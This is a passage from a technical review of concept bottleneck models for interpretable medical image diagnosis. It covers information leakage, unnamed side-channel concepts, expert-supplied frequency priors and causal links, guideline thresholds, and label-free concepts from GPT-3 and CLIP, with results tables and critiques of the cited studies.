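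A simpler check is to train one diagnosis head on fractional concept values and another on yes/no values, then compare their accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the fractional version does better, the list may be irrelevant to the task or need refining with an expert's help. In the knee example, the fractional version detects 100 diseased knees and the yes/no version detects 70. The check needs no new labels, but it can't show what causes a gap. For the birds, there was a gap of almost three percentage points between the joint model and the plain yes/no model, even though the list was complete.

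Researchers can also test a design on artificial data where the concepts reveal nothing about the outcome, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with fractional concept values scored well on such data, while those with yes/no values scored only about 50%. Yes/no values don't fully prevent leakage, however. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could together capture a surprising amount about an image, since each one can narrow the possibilities.

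Only four of the ten concept-based architectures compared by Sinha and Zhang include a change intended to prevent leakage. One of the four, GlanceNets, is designed to separate the independent factors that make up an image before matching them to concepts, and it rejects images unlike those it was trained on. Rejecting such images could help in cases like the digit experiment, where the training data contained no examples of either concept.

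*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that not all leakage is undesirable. In the knee example, a screening programme that never shows the concept values would do better with the leaky model, which finds 30 more patients. However, the same model is dangerous to use when a radiologist corrects its findings.

### Pain that the standard grade did not explain

Comparing a list of concepts with an outcome can reveal only the gaps that affect that outcome. If radiologists supply both the findings and the grade, a sign they all overlook will affect neither, and the list will still appear complete.

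*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training a network to predict the knee pain each patient reported instead of the radiologists' grade. It used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, as Koh and colleagues did. Black patients in the study reported more pain than other patients, even when their X-rays had the same grade. One possible explanation was that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

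The researchers measured how much of this racial gap in pain disappeared when they compared patients with equally severe arthritis. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade, used as the measure of severity, accounted for 9% of the gap (confidence interval 3% to 16%). The network's prediction accounted for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. The researchers also found that the network's advantage depended on a racially and socially diverse training set.

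The X-rays therefore contain information related to pain that the standard grade omits, and the omission matters more for some patients than for others. A CBM trained to reproduce the scale Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957 would omit the same information, however accurate its labels. If doctors use the grade to decide who gets surgery, they may be less likely to offer treatment to patients whose pain it doesn't reflect.

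The study is good evidence that radiologists' vocabulary is incomplete for pain, but it does not identify what is missing, because the network's prediction is a single number. That number may partly reflect features that accompany pain without causing it, and 57% of the gap remained after adjusting for the prediction. The 9% does not measure how much a longer list of individual findings could explain. The radiologists may still have graded the knees correctly, since their scale was not designed to predict pain.

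### Giving the missing information its own channel

One remedy is to add unnamed concepts and let the network learn what they represent. In the knee example, an unnamed yes/no concept could mark the 30 knees with the unlisted finding. The "bone spur" value could then correctly be 0 for those knees, and the model would still detect all 100 diseased knees. A radiologist could correct a mistaken "bone spur" value without disturbing the rest.

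Adding an unnamed value to a model does not guarantee that it will carry only the information the named concepts miss. Mahinpei and colleagues added one to their two-concept model, hoping it would represent the missing quantity. It did not do so consistently across training runs, and it sometimes carried information about the two named concepts instead. Concept whitening, which makes the values uncorrelated, did not prevent leakage either. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers could still predict each of three concepts from any of the axes. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and the head receives more detail from each axis than the single number used to check that axis.

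Havasi and colleagues also use unnamed concepts as a side channel, but every concept, named or unnamed, has a value of yes or no. The network therefore can't pass extra information through fractional values of the named concepts. To imitate an incomplete list, they hid some of the known concepts, and they added 20 unnamed concepts for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The models then predicted the outcome about as well as a leaky joint CBM.

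Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel might carry the whole answer and make corrections useless. If the unnamed concept marked all 100 diseased knees, for example, removing a spur the model had wrongly detected would not change its prediction. This did not happen in Havasi and colleagues' experiments. For the hospital records, corrections worked as well as they did with the full list, and for the birds they were less effective only when the model had one or two groups of named concepts. But both tasks had clear, reliable concepts. The warning score, for instance, is calculated from vital signs, and the researchers derived its concepts from the same measurements. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a side channel would work with ambiguous findings on a scan.

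The main drawback is a less complete explanation, because a doctor can see that an unnamed concept counted towards the diagnosis but not what it represents. Havasi and colleagues therefore let the user switch the channel off. The model then bases its prediction on the named concepts alone and loses the extra accuracy, so in the knee example it would miss the 30 patients again.

The extra computing time is small compared with weeks of a specialist's time. Training took about 19 times as long for the hospital records and 5.6 times as long for the birds, but the longer runs still took only about 2.6 and 4.9 hours on a single graphics processor.

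### Unnamed concepts in medical images

Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, tested unnamed concepts on four medical datasets. Their model uses a separate small module for each named concept to extract the relevant features from a shared description of the image and turn them into a score. The model also has a few modules for unnamed concepts, usually as many as there are possible diagnoses. The final layer combines all the scores, and a penalty during training discourages the unnamed concepts from resembling the named ones or each other.

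The four datasets were Derm7pt, SkinCon, LIDC-IDRI and BrEaST. BrEaST has 254 breast ultrasound images labelled with seven concepts. The table gives the AUC for diagnosis.

| Dataset | Standard network | Named concepts only | With unnamed concepts | Gain from unnamed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 0.920 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.030 |
| SkinCon | 0.799 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.014 |
| BrEaST | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.007 |
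| LIDC-IDRI | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.003 |

The gain is clearest for Derm7pt, which is also the only dataset where the model with named concepts alone fell noticeably short of the standard network. This fits dermatologists' knowledge that some melanomas lack the features on the seven-point checklist. But the AUC varied irregularly with the number of unnamed concepts (0.918 with one, 0.940 with two, 0.922 with three and 0.931 with five), which suggests that some of the 0.030 gain is due to chance. For BrEaST, the gain is much smaller than the variation between test runs, and the proportion of correct diagnoses fell slightly.

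The tiny gain for LIDC-IDRI does not show that its eight concepts are enough to recognise cancer. Wang and colleagues defined a nodule as malignant if the radiologists' average malignancy rating was above 3, so the model was predicting the opinion of the same radiologists who had rated the concepts. The list may be nearly complete for predicting that opinion and still omit signs that would help predict biopsy results.

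Detection of the named concepts also improved on some datasets. The AUC for the BrEaST concepts rose from 0.732 to 0.778, and the average error for the lung concepts fell by about a fifth. Detection may have improved because the unnamed concepts captured unrelated information that would otherwise have leaked into the named concepts' scores. But Wang and colleagues did not measure leakage, and fractional scores can carry extra information, so some may still have leaked. The penalty would not prevent this, because it compares the internal vectors that represent the concepts, not how the scores vary from patient to patient.

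They did test whether the diagnosis depended on the concept scores, by setting scores above a chosen threshold to zero. With the lowest thresholds, which erased the most scores, the AUC dropped to about 0.5. A leaky model would show the same drop, because erasing a score also erases any other information hidden in it. The test confirms that the model uses its concept scores, but not that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

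The new concepts still have no names. In their examples, Wang and colleagues label them "C1" and "C2" beside heatmaps, and they leave describing them in words to future work.

### Checking where the network finds a concept

Another way to test a concept is to see which part of the image determines its value. If the value for "bone spur" depends on an area far from the edge of the joint, it probably represents something else. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heatmaps to check this and found that a bird model's value for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, while its value for leg colour did not depend on the legs. Sinha and Zhang describe a later study in which CBMs still predicted values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it.

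Heatmaps can themselves be wrong, so Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead make the network redraw the image with more or less of the concept. Their method has four steps:

1. They train an image generator on the medical images, and an encoder that turns any image into a code from which the generator can recreate it.
2. They train a concept predictor on these codes.
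3. For a chosen concept, they change the code by increasing amounts in the direction that raises or lowers the concept's value, and generate a new image each time.
4. They compare each new image with the recreated original, and mark the areas that change consistently across several of the comparisons.

The marked area shows what the network uses as evidence for the concept. If raising "bone spur" makes a bony projection grow at the edge of the joint, the concept is probably sound, but if raising it darkens a corner of the X-ray, the network has learned a misleading cue. Experts don't have to outline the finding in the training images, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the marked area makes sense.

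Fang and colleagues applied the method to 3,611 skin lesion images with seven melanoma concepts and 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 concepts. They measured concept detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of real findings that the model detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The average score was 63% for the skin lesions, the same as for a model trained with experts' outlines of the findings, and 39% for the chest X-rays, the same as for a standard CBM. The check therefore did not make concept detection worse, but 39% is low, and a model can use the right part of an image and still misidentify the finding there.

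The evidence that the method finds the right places is a set of example images, in which the marked areas were smaller and more specific than those of rival methods. The skin dataset includes outlines of the findings, so the researchers could have measured how well the marked areas overlap with them, but they do not report this. The method can also only mark areas that the generator can redraw, so it would miss a rare finding that the generator never learned to reproduce.

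The check is designed to detect when the network reads a concept from the wrong place. In the knee example, it might expose the leakage if the unlisted finding were away from the joint margin, because raising the "bone spur" value could then change that other area too. It would be much less useful if both findings appeared in the same place.

Fang and colleagues' system cannot show that a concept is missing from its list. It diagnoses melanoma when it predicts at least two of the seven concepts, and calls a chest X-ray abnormal when it predicts at least one of the 14. This fixed rule has no weights that training could adjust to exploit a hidden signal, but it also ignores anything outside the list. The system would classify a melanoma with none of the seven features as harmless, even if all seven concept maps were correct.

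## Expert knowledge given once instead of image by image

A dermatologist needs weeks to label a few thousand skin photographs, but much of what she knows applies to skin lesions in general. She could list the signs of melanoma, estimate how often each one appears in melanomas and in harmless moles, and say which signs should count most. Several methods collect this general knowledge from experts once and use software to apply it to thousands of images. Because general knowledge doesn't identify which images show a finding, each method needs another source for that, such as existing radiology reports or the diagnoses in the training data.

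### A list of phrases that took 20 minutes

Rafferty and colleagues used written radiology reports to build XpertXAI, their chest X-ray model. They took 35,893 X-rays and the matching reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, and used six labels: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

A consultant radiologist went through a sample of reports for each label, highlighted the phrases that matter for the diagnosis, and grouped them into 17 concepts. Five concepts concern lung cancer, including "mass", "nodule" and "irregular hilum" (the hilum is where airways and vessels enter the lung). The radiologist provided the list in about 20 minutes. Software then searched every report for the phrases, skipped negated mentions such as "no nodule", and recorded each concept as present or absent.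 The researchers trained an independent CBM on these records.

Labelling the same images by hand would take 610,181 judgements, or about 340 hours at two seconds per judgement. At one minute per image, it would take about 600 hours. This comparison overstates the time saved by the list, because radiologists had already spent many hours reading the X-rays and writing the reports. The 20 minutes made that work usable for training, and a hospital without matching reports could not save the same time.

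Reports are also less thorough than a checklist. A radiologist who finds a large mass may not mention a slightly enlarged heart, and the software then records the heart as normal. The knee data have the same flaw, since a 0 can mean that nobody checked for the finding.

### How much the radiologist's list improved the model

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertXAI with a CBM called XCBs, which learns its concepts from the reports without an expert, and with CXR-LLaVA, a model that writes a report for each X-ray. They also trained a standard network, InceptionV3. The table gives F1 scores on 3,590 test images.

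| Model | Where its concepts come from | Concept F1 | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | The radiologist's list | 0.842 | 0.866 |
| XCBs | Learned from reports | 0.799 | 0.792 |
| CXR-LLaVA | Its own written report | 0.658 | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | None | not applicable | 0.740 |

The scoring method favours XpertXAI in two ways. The correct concepts were identified by searching the test reports for the radiologist's phrases, which XpertXAI had trained on and XCBs had not. The researchers also counted XpertXAI's two highest-scoring concepts but XCBs' five highest, so if a report mentions only two findings, at least three of XCBs' answers must be wrong. XCBs' precision, the share of its concepts that were correct, was indeed much lower than XpertXAI's (0.588 against 0.772), while its recall was almost as high (0.854 against 0.882).

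It is also hard to credit the expert for the label scores. With the same 17 concepts, XpertXAI's label F1 was 0.866 with a decision tree as the diagnosis head, but 0.688 with a small neural network, which is lower than XCBs' score. Changing the head therefore made a larger difference to F1 than the gap between XCBs and XpertXAI with the decision tree. The standard network's figures also look inconsistent, because its F1 of 0.740 is higher than both its precision (0.555) and its recall (0.731), which is impossible if all three are averages over the same classes with the same weights.

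Some of the concepts nearly repeat the diagnosis. The only concept for cardiomegaly is "enlarged heart", which is what the word means, and the concepts for pleural effusion include "effusion". Such concepts make the label easy to predict, but a doctor who asks why the model diagnosed cardiomegaly learns nothing from being told that the heart is enlarged. The lung cancer concepts are more informative because a mass or an irregular hilum is evidence for cancer rather than another name for it.

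One radiologist reviewed explanations for 60 X-rays and gave most heatmaps 0 out of 3. XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 for every healthy X-ray and for most of those with cancer, and the radiologist's only complaint was that the model sometimes confused masses with nodules. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on X-rays with cancer but did worse on healthy ones, where it listed findings that were not there.

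The review may have favoured XpertXAI. The paper describes both the person who wrote the list and the reviewer as a consultant radiologist, and if they were the same person, XpertXAI's explanations used the reviewer's own words. The methods' outputs also look so different that the reviewer almost certainly knew which method produced each one. The scores measure whether an explanation seemed relevant, and nobody tested whether it helped a radiologist diagnose cancer.

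### Letting software build the list and clinicians cut it

Software can also collect the vocabulary. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, used a language model to extract every observation from tens of thousands of CT reports. This produced 376,194 distinct phrases, far more than any radiologist could list. Their system, ACT, describes a scan by how well it matches each phrase. They trained linear probes on these descriptions to predict 221 diagnoses recorded in patients' health records.

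The probes reached an average AUC of 0.709 on 2,612 scans of a type not used to train the image model. To find out what each probe had learned, the researchers ranked the phrases by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights. A phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 probes.

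Calcified arteries are not evidence of a urinary infection, but Wu and colleagues suggest that this group of phrases reflects age-linked disease of the heart and vessels, so the probe may be predicting which patients are old and ill. The ranking made sense for other diagnoses, such as pneumonia and bronchiectasis (widened airways), where every leading phrase described the disease or something related to it. A person could tell the sensible probes from the others by reading the phrases, but not from a good AUC.

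The researchers then used clinical knowledge to filter the phrases. For each of 86 diagnoses, they applied a set of rules that kept only phrases describing the disease or something associated with it, and removed mentions of drains, catheters and other hardware. They retrained the probes on the remaining phrases, typically 1,744, or less than 0.5% of the original list. The average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the full list. AUC rose for 55 diagnoses and fell for 31. For hypovolaemia (low blood volume), it was 0.730 with 56 phrases and 0.708 with the full list.

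Removing a phrase does not necessarily remove the information it represents. ACT summarises each scan in 768 numbers before comparing it with the phrases, so 1,744 match scores could together preserve much of that summary, including signs of age. Short lists like the one for hypovolaemia can preserve less of it. Wu and colleagues also stress that their ranking describes a probe as a whole. It does not show that calcified arteries determined any one patient's prediction, or that the filter stopped them from doing so.

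### Stating how often a finding occurs

Many archives have diagnoses but no useful reports. For these, an expert can supply a class-level prior, meaning how often each concept occurs in each diagnostic class. For example, a concept might occur in 80% of malignant masses and 40% of benign ones. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025) trained concept predictors using such frequencies, without concept labels on individual images.

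This approach requires very little information. One of the datasets, WBCatt, has 10,198 photographs of white blood cells, covering five cell types and 29 concepts such as the shape of the nucleus. Labelling every concept in every photograph takes 295,742 entries, while a table of how often each concept occurs in each cell type takes only 145.

For each training image, their method draws a random list of concepts using the frequencies for the image's class. If 80% of melanomas have an irregular network, the list for a melanoma includes it four times out of five. The network uses this list to strengthen its features for the concepts drawn, then predicts the probability of every concept. Four penalties guide training:

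- The triplet loss makes the features of two images from the same class more alike than those of two images from different classes.
- The class-matching loss multiplies an image's predicted concepts by each class's frequencies, adds up the products, and penalises the model unless the correct class has the highest total.
- The frequency loss compares a concept's average predicted probability within a class, p̄, with the stated frequency, π. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds π × log(π / p̄) over each group of mutually exclusive concepts.
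- The entropy loss encourages the network to strengthen a few concepts strongly instead of many weakly.

After training, the model needs only the image. The table shows how well it predicted concepts on WBCatt and on PH2, a set of 200 skin images with eight concepts.

| Training information | WBCatt concept F1 | PH2 concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels on every image | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Frequencies, all four losses | 79.0% | 69.0% |
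| Frequencies, without the frequency loss | 57.7% | 47.2% |
| Best vision-language model, no concept training | 41.4% | 43.8% |

Frequencies therefore provided much of the benefit of full labelling, but only when the model was trained with the frequency loss. The stated frequency of an atypical pigment network in melanomas was 0.97, and the model's average predicted probability was 0.97 with the loss and 0.00 without it. The stated frequency is so precise that it probably came from counting labels in the dataset, and a dermatologist estimating it from memory might have been less accurate.

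Diagnosis worked well only on the larger datasets. On white blood cells, a CBM trained with frequencies had an F1 of 95.2%, close to the 96.1% of one trained with labels. On PH2, the F1 with frequencies fell to 45.2%, compared with 77.1% for the labelled CBM and 95.0% for a standard network. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and poor predictions of the concepts that matter most for melanoma. Variational information pursuit, which checks one concept at a time and can skip unreliable ones, reached 87.5% with the same frequencies. On two other datasets, of skin lesions and chest X-rays, a language model supplied the frequencies, and the CBMs scored 6 to 8 percentage points below a standard network.

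### Why matching the average is not enough

A network can match the frequency of every finding without recognising any of them. Suppose spiculation occurs in 80 of 100 malignant masses and 40 of 100 benign ones. A model that recognises cancer by some other sign could give every malignant mass a spiculation score of 0.8 and every benign mass 0.4. Both averages would be exactly right, but each score would depend only on the diagnosis and not on whether the mass is spiculated.

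This model would even look fairly good at detecting spiculation. Of the 120 spiculated masses, 80 are malignant and score 0.8. Of the 80 masses without spiculation, 60 are benign and score 0.4. If we pick one mass from each group, the spiculated one scores higher half the time (80/120 × 60/80), and the two tie another 42% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.71.

The frequencies provide information beyond the diagnosis when the classes overlap in different ways for different concepts. Detecting spicules may also be easier to learn than imitating them, but the loss does not require the network to detect real spicules. Labels on a few images can supply what the averages lack by distinguishing a malignant mass with spicules from one without.

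### A few labels combined with frequencies

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, combined the two. They used 1,318 images of breast masses and 1,545 of breast calcifications for training, both from a public mammography collection, and 1,204 lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI. They gave the models concept labels for between 0% and 100% of the patients and diagnoses for all of them. Their training loss is

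diagnosis error (all patients) + λ₁ × concept error (labelled patients) + λ₂ × frequency loss (unlabelled patients) + λ₃ × anchor

The frequency loss takes the unlabelled images of one class in a training batch and compares the average prediction p̄ for each concept with the stated frequency π:

−π × log(p̄) − (1 − π) × log(1 − p̄)

For a frequency of 0.8, this loss equals 0.69 when the average prediction is 0.5 and falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the average is 0.8. The comparison is rough because a batch has only 32 images. If a finding occurs in 80% of malignant masses overall, its true share in a batch with 16 malignant masses would often be about 70% or 90%, yet the loss still pulls the average prediction towards 80%.

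The frequencies also set the starting weights of the diagnosis head, which is a weighted sum. The weight for a concept is

w = logit P(malignant | concept present) − logit P(malignant | concept absent)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose 80% of masses with a finding are malignant, compared with 40% of those without it. Then

w = log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.4 / 0.6) = 1.39 + 0.41 ≈ 1.79

The finding multiplies the odds of cancer by e^1.79, or about 6. The formula gives the same weight if 80% of malignant masses and 40% of benign ones have the finding. An expert who knows how often a finding occurs in each class can supply the weight without knowing how common cancer is at the hospital. The anchor is an optional penalty for moving the weights away from these starting values.

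With concept labels for 10% of patients, the method detected concepts better than a standard CBM in all three tasks.

| Task | Standard CBM, concept AUC | With priors, concept AUC | With priors, diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 | 0.825 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.767 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.764 |

The diagnoses remained about as accurate as those of a standard network. Vision-language models that received no concept labels had concept AUCs of around 0.50, so they detected these findings no better than chance. However, the lung model's AUC of 0.642 is still too low for a radiologist to rely on its description of a nodule. Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge that the averages can also hide complete failures on rare findings.

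### Which part of the method helped, and where its numbers came from

Ma and Gilhuijs removed one component at a time and averaged the concept AUC over models with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients labelled. They also tried replacing the frequencies counted from the dataset with manual priors, which express general radiological knowledge.

| Version | Breast masses | Breast calcifications | Lung nodules |
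|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
| Full method, counted priors | 0.716 | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| Full method, manual priors | 0.681 | 0.726 | 0.626 |
| Without the frequency loss | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.619 |
| With random starting weights | 0.653 | 0.671 | 0.603 |
| Without the anchor | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.628 |

The starting weights mattered most. Once they were in place, removing the frequency loss made little difference, in contrast to Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' results. Ma and Gilhuijs think that sensible weights stabilise the link between concepts and diagnosis, probably because training on diagnoses also adjusts the concept predictor. If "spiculated" happens to start with a negative weight, every malignant training image pushes the predicted spiculation down, even though spiculation is a sign of cancer. When the weight is positive, those same images push the prediction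 up, as they should.

That push applies to every malignant mass, whether or not it has spicules. Some of the gain in concept AUC could therefore come from concept values that track the diagnosis, as in the example where the AUC was 0.71. Measuring the AUC separately among malignant and benign masses would show how much, but Ma and Gilhuijs report only the average over all masses.

The counted priors also required the labels that the method is supposed to do without. The researchers calculated them from the concept labels of all the training patients, so at "10% labelling" the frequencies still included the 90% of labels that they treated as missing in the rest of the training. They also used concept labels to choose the strength of the frequency loss. A hospital with no concept labels could not calculate the priors or choose the strength this way.

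The manual priors are closer to what such a hospital could use, and they achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over the standard CBM for masses and calcifications and nearly all of it for lung nodules. A hospital could also count frequencies in a small sample. If it labelled 130 masses and 65 were malignant, its estimate for a finding that occurs in 80% of malignant masses would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true frequency. But it would expect to see only about one example of a finding that occurs in 2% of them.

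Finally, Ma and Gilhuijs used the recorded labels to correct the concepts that the 10% models had predicted wrongly. The diagnosis AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for nodules. The large gain for nodules is less impressive because the same radiologists rated both the concepts and how malignant each nodule seemed. Correcting the concepts barely helped for masses, which suggests that better concept detection alone would not improve the diagnosis much.

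Head weights that started from priors hardly changed during training. When no patient had concept labels, they moved by less than 0.5%, while weights that started from random values moved by 85–152%. The expert's frequencies in effect became the diagnostic rule, and any faults in that rule remained. For example, the formula treats each concept separately. If two findings always occur together and each has a weight of 1.79, the head multiplies the odds of cancer by 36 when the evidence justifies only 6. The AUC would not necessarily reveal this, because it measures the order of the scores, not whether the probabilities are right.

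### Telling a model which findings matter

An expert can also give the rule directly. Pang, Ke and colleagues, in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked a pathologist to look at 50 photographs of white blood cells, ten of each type, and rate 11 concepts as high, medium or low in importance for recognising each type. For example, the colour of the granules is important for recognising eosinophils, but the shape of the cell is not.

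During training, the method deletes one concept at a time and measures the change Δ in the predicted probability. The penalty is 1 − Δ for a concept of high importance and Δ for one of low importance. Suppose granule colour has high importance, cell shape has low importance, and a model predicts with 90% probability that a cell is an eosinophil. If deleting granule colour lowers this to 50%, Δ is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. If deleting cell shape lowers it to 89%, Δ and the penalty are both 0.01. The model can reduce its penalty by relying more on colour.

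The ratings made almost no difference on photographs like those used for training, where the F1 score was already above 99%. They helped on photographs from other laboratories with different stains and equipment. One version improved from 66.3% to 70.5% on one outside collection and from 54.5% to 58.4% on another. Random ratings gave 67.4% and 52.7%, so the pathologist's knowledge probably accounts for most of the gain. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but the average score rose in all 12 comparisons on outside cell images and in all six on outside skin images. For the skin model, Pang and colleagues took the ratings from the text of the SkinCon paper, so they needed no new expert time.

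### Diseases that cause findings

The penalty only encourages a model to follow the expert. A stricter approach builds the expert's rule into the model's structure, so the model cannot learn links the expert ruled out. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) takes this approach with XpertCausal, a successor to XpertXAI.

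A radiologist marked each finding-label pair in a table of 11 findings and six diagnostic labels as strongly linked, weakly linked or not linked. Of the 66 pairs, 10 are strongly linked and 11 are weakly linked. "Mass", for example, is strongly linked to suspected cancer and weakly to pleural effusion. "Pleural disease" is strongly linked to effusion and weakly to four other conditions.

Most CBMs calculate a diagnosis directly from the findings. XpertCausal starts from the diseases and calculates how likely they are to produce each finding, using a formula called a noisy-OR:

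P(finding) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Each η is the strength of the link between the finding and one of the diseases the patient has, and b is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. The radiologist's table sets the starting strengths and fixes the missing links at zero. Training adjusts only the 21 remaining links.

Suppose an effusion has a strength of 0.7 for producing "pleural disease", heart failure has 0.1, and b is 0.05. The finding then has a 5% chance of appearing in a patient with neither condition and a 71.5% chance in one with an effusion. To diagnose a patient, the model reverses the calculation with Bayes' rule. If 10% of patients have an effusion and we ignore other diseases, a patient with the finding has a probability of

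(0.1 × 0.715) / (0.1 × 0.715 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

With six labels there are at most 64 combinations to consider, so the model can check them all.

This structure also lets one disease explain a finding that would otherwise point to another. Heart failure raises the probability of "pleural disease" 2.9-fold in a patient without an effusion (from 5% to 14.5%), but only 1.04-fold in a patient with one, because the effusion already accounts for the finding. A weighted sum would add the same number of points for heart failure in both cases.

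The researchers also trained a version that could learn links between any disease and any finding, to separate the effect of the structure from that of the radiologist's table. All the concept models used the same concept predictor. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the diagnosis was correct.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
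| XpertCausal, with the radiologist's links | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same structure, all links learned | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The radiologist's table raised the AUC by 0.034, a useful gain for filling in 66 cells. The unrestricted version had learned some strange links, such as one with a strength of 0.46 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable". This is possibly because a report on a collapsed lung may still call the heart unremarkable, and the phrase search doesn't identify which organ the word refers to. If so, the table helped partly by protecting the model from errors in its automatic labels.

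XpertXAI's F1 was 0.866 in 2025 but 0.680 here, after Rafferty and colleagues had taken the diagnoses from the reports, allowed more than one per patient and merged several concepts. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the drop shows how much the score depends on how the researchers prepare the data. One radiologist wrote the whole table, and no radiologist has yet evaluated XpertCausal's explanations.

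### Published criteria as part of the network

Sometimes the rule already exists in a clinical guideline. Doctors use the RANO 2.0 criteria to compare two MRI scans and judge whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. The disease counts as progressing if the tumour's volume has grown by at least 40% or its cross-sectional area by at least 25%, or if a new lesion has appeared. A fall of at least 65% in volume or 50% in area counts as a partial response. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) builds these thresholds into a CBM.

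A network estimates the tumour's size on both scans. Fixed formulas then calculate the percentage changes in size and check them against the thresholds. A small trained network combines these results with two separate inputs, the time between the scans and the presence of new lesions, to classify the outcome as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progression.

Suppose the model estimates that a tumour has grown from 10 to 13 cm³, an increase of 30%, which is below the threshold for progression. If a radiologist corrects the second volume to 15 cm³, the formulas recalculate the increase as 50% and mark the threshold as crossed. In the knee CBM, by contrast, correcting one finding left related ones unchanged.

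The dataset has 361 pairs of scans from 91 patients. Each score is the average F1 across the four answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds alone, with the model's measurements | 0.238 |
| CBM that finds its own concepts | 0.254 |
| Thresholds alone, with the dataset's measurements | 0.346 |
| TRACE | 0.477 |
| Three published standard models | 0.500–0.616 |

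Even with the dataset's own measurements, the thresholds alone identified none of the 26 complete responses and missed 41% of the progressions. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the doctors who assigned the answers also considered steroid treatment, the patient's condition and disease that is hard to measure. The measurements also came from automatic tumour outlines, which may contain errors. The published rule described only part of how experts had judged these patients, and the trained final step recovered some of the rest.

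Replacing the fixed formulas with trained ones lowered the score from 0.696 to 0.321, and removing the structure altogether lowered it to 0.355. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of the rules, because they come from a single split of the patients, the one on which the full model did best. The full model averaged 0.477 over all five splits.

Besides each estimated volume, the final step receives the internal numbers from which the network calculated that volume. Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers may carry information that the measurements do not express. The fixed rules prevent leakage through the percentages and thresholds, but not through these internal numbers.

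Correcting the concepts helped only when the researchers chose the right ones. They replaced up to eight values with the recorded ones, starting with those that had improved the score most on the same patients, and the average F1 was 0.576. When they chose the values at random, it was 0.392, lower than with no corrections. The formulas help to explain why corrections can lower the score. Suppose a tumour grew from 10 to 12 cm³, but the model underestimated both volumes by a fifth, at 8 and 9.6 cm³. Its estimate of the growth would still be correct, at 20%. If a radiologist corrected only the second volume, the estimated growth would become 50%, and the model would wrongly mark the threshold for progression as crossed.

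## Concepts supplied by language models, vision-language models and the network itself

A radiologist's list, a table of frequencies and a published guideline all come from people who know the disease. Large language models were trained on much of what such people have written, so researchers have tried using models in place of experts. A language model can write the concept vocabulary, and a vision-language model can label the images. A system can do either one without the other. Experts spend far more time on labels than on a vocabulary, so automatic labelling would save more time, but it has also proved much harder.

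### How the label-free CBM works

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made both substitutions in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, which converts a trained image network into a CBM in four steps.

1. The language model GPT-3 writes the vocabulary. For each class, it lists the most important features for recognising the class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
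2. Filters shorten the list. They delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that nearly repeat a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases that fit none of the training images well according to CLIP, a general VLM from OpenAI.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining phrase. The researchers train a new layer on top of the original network so that each concept value follows CLIP's scores for one phrase, and they delete concepts that follow the scores too loosely.
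4. A weighted sum of the concept values predicts the class. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, which leaves 25 to 35 concepts per class.

CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers of equal length. It multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. If an image becomes (0.6, 0.8) and "yellow beak" becomes (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.96. If "webbed feet" becomes (1, 0), its score for the same image is 0.6.

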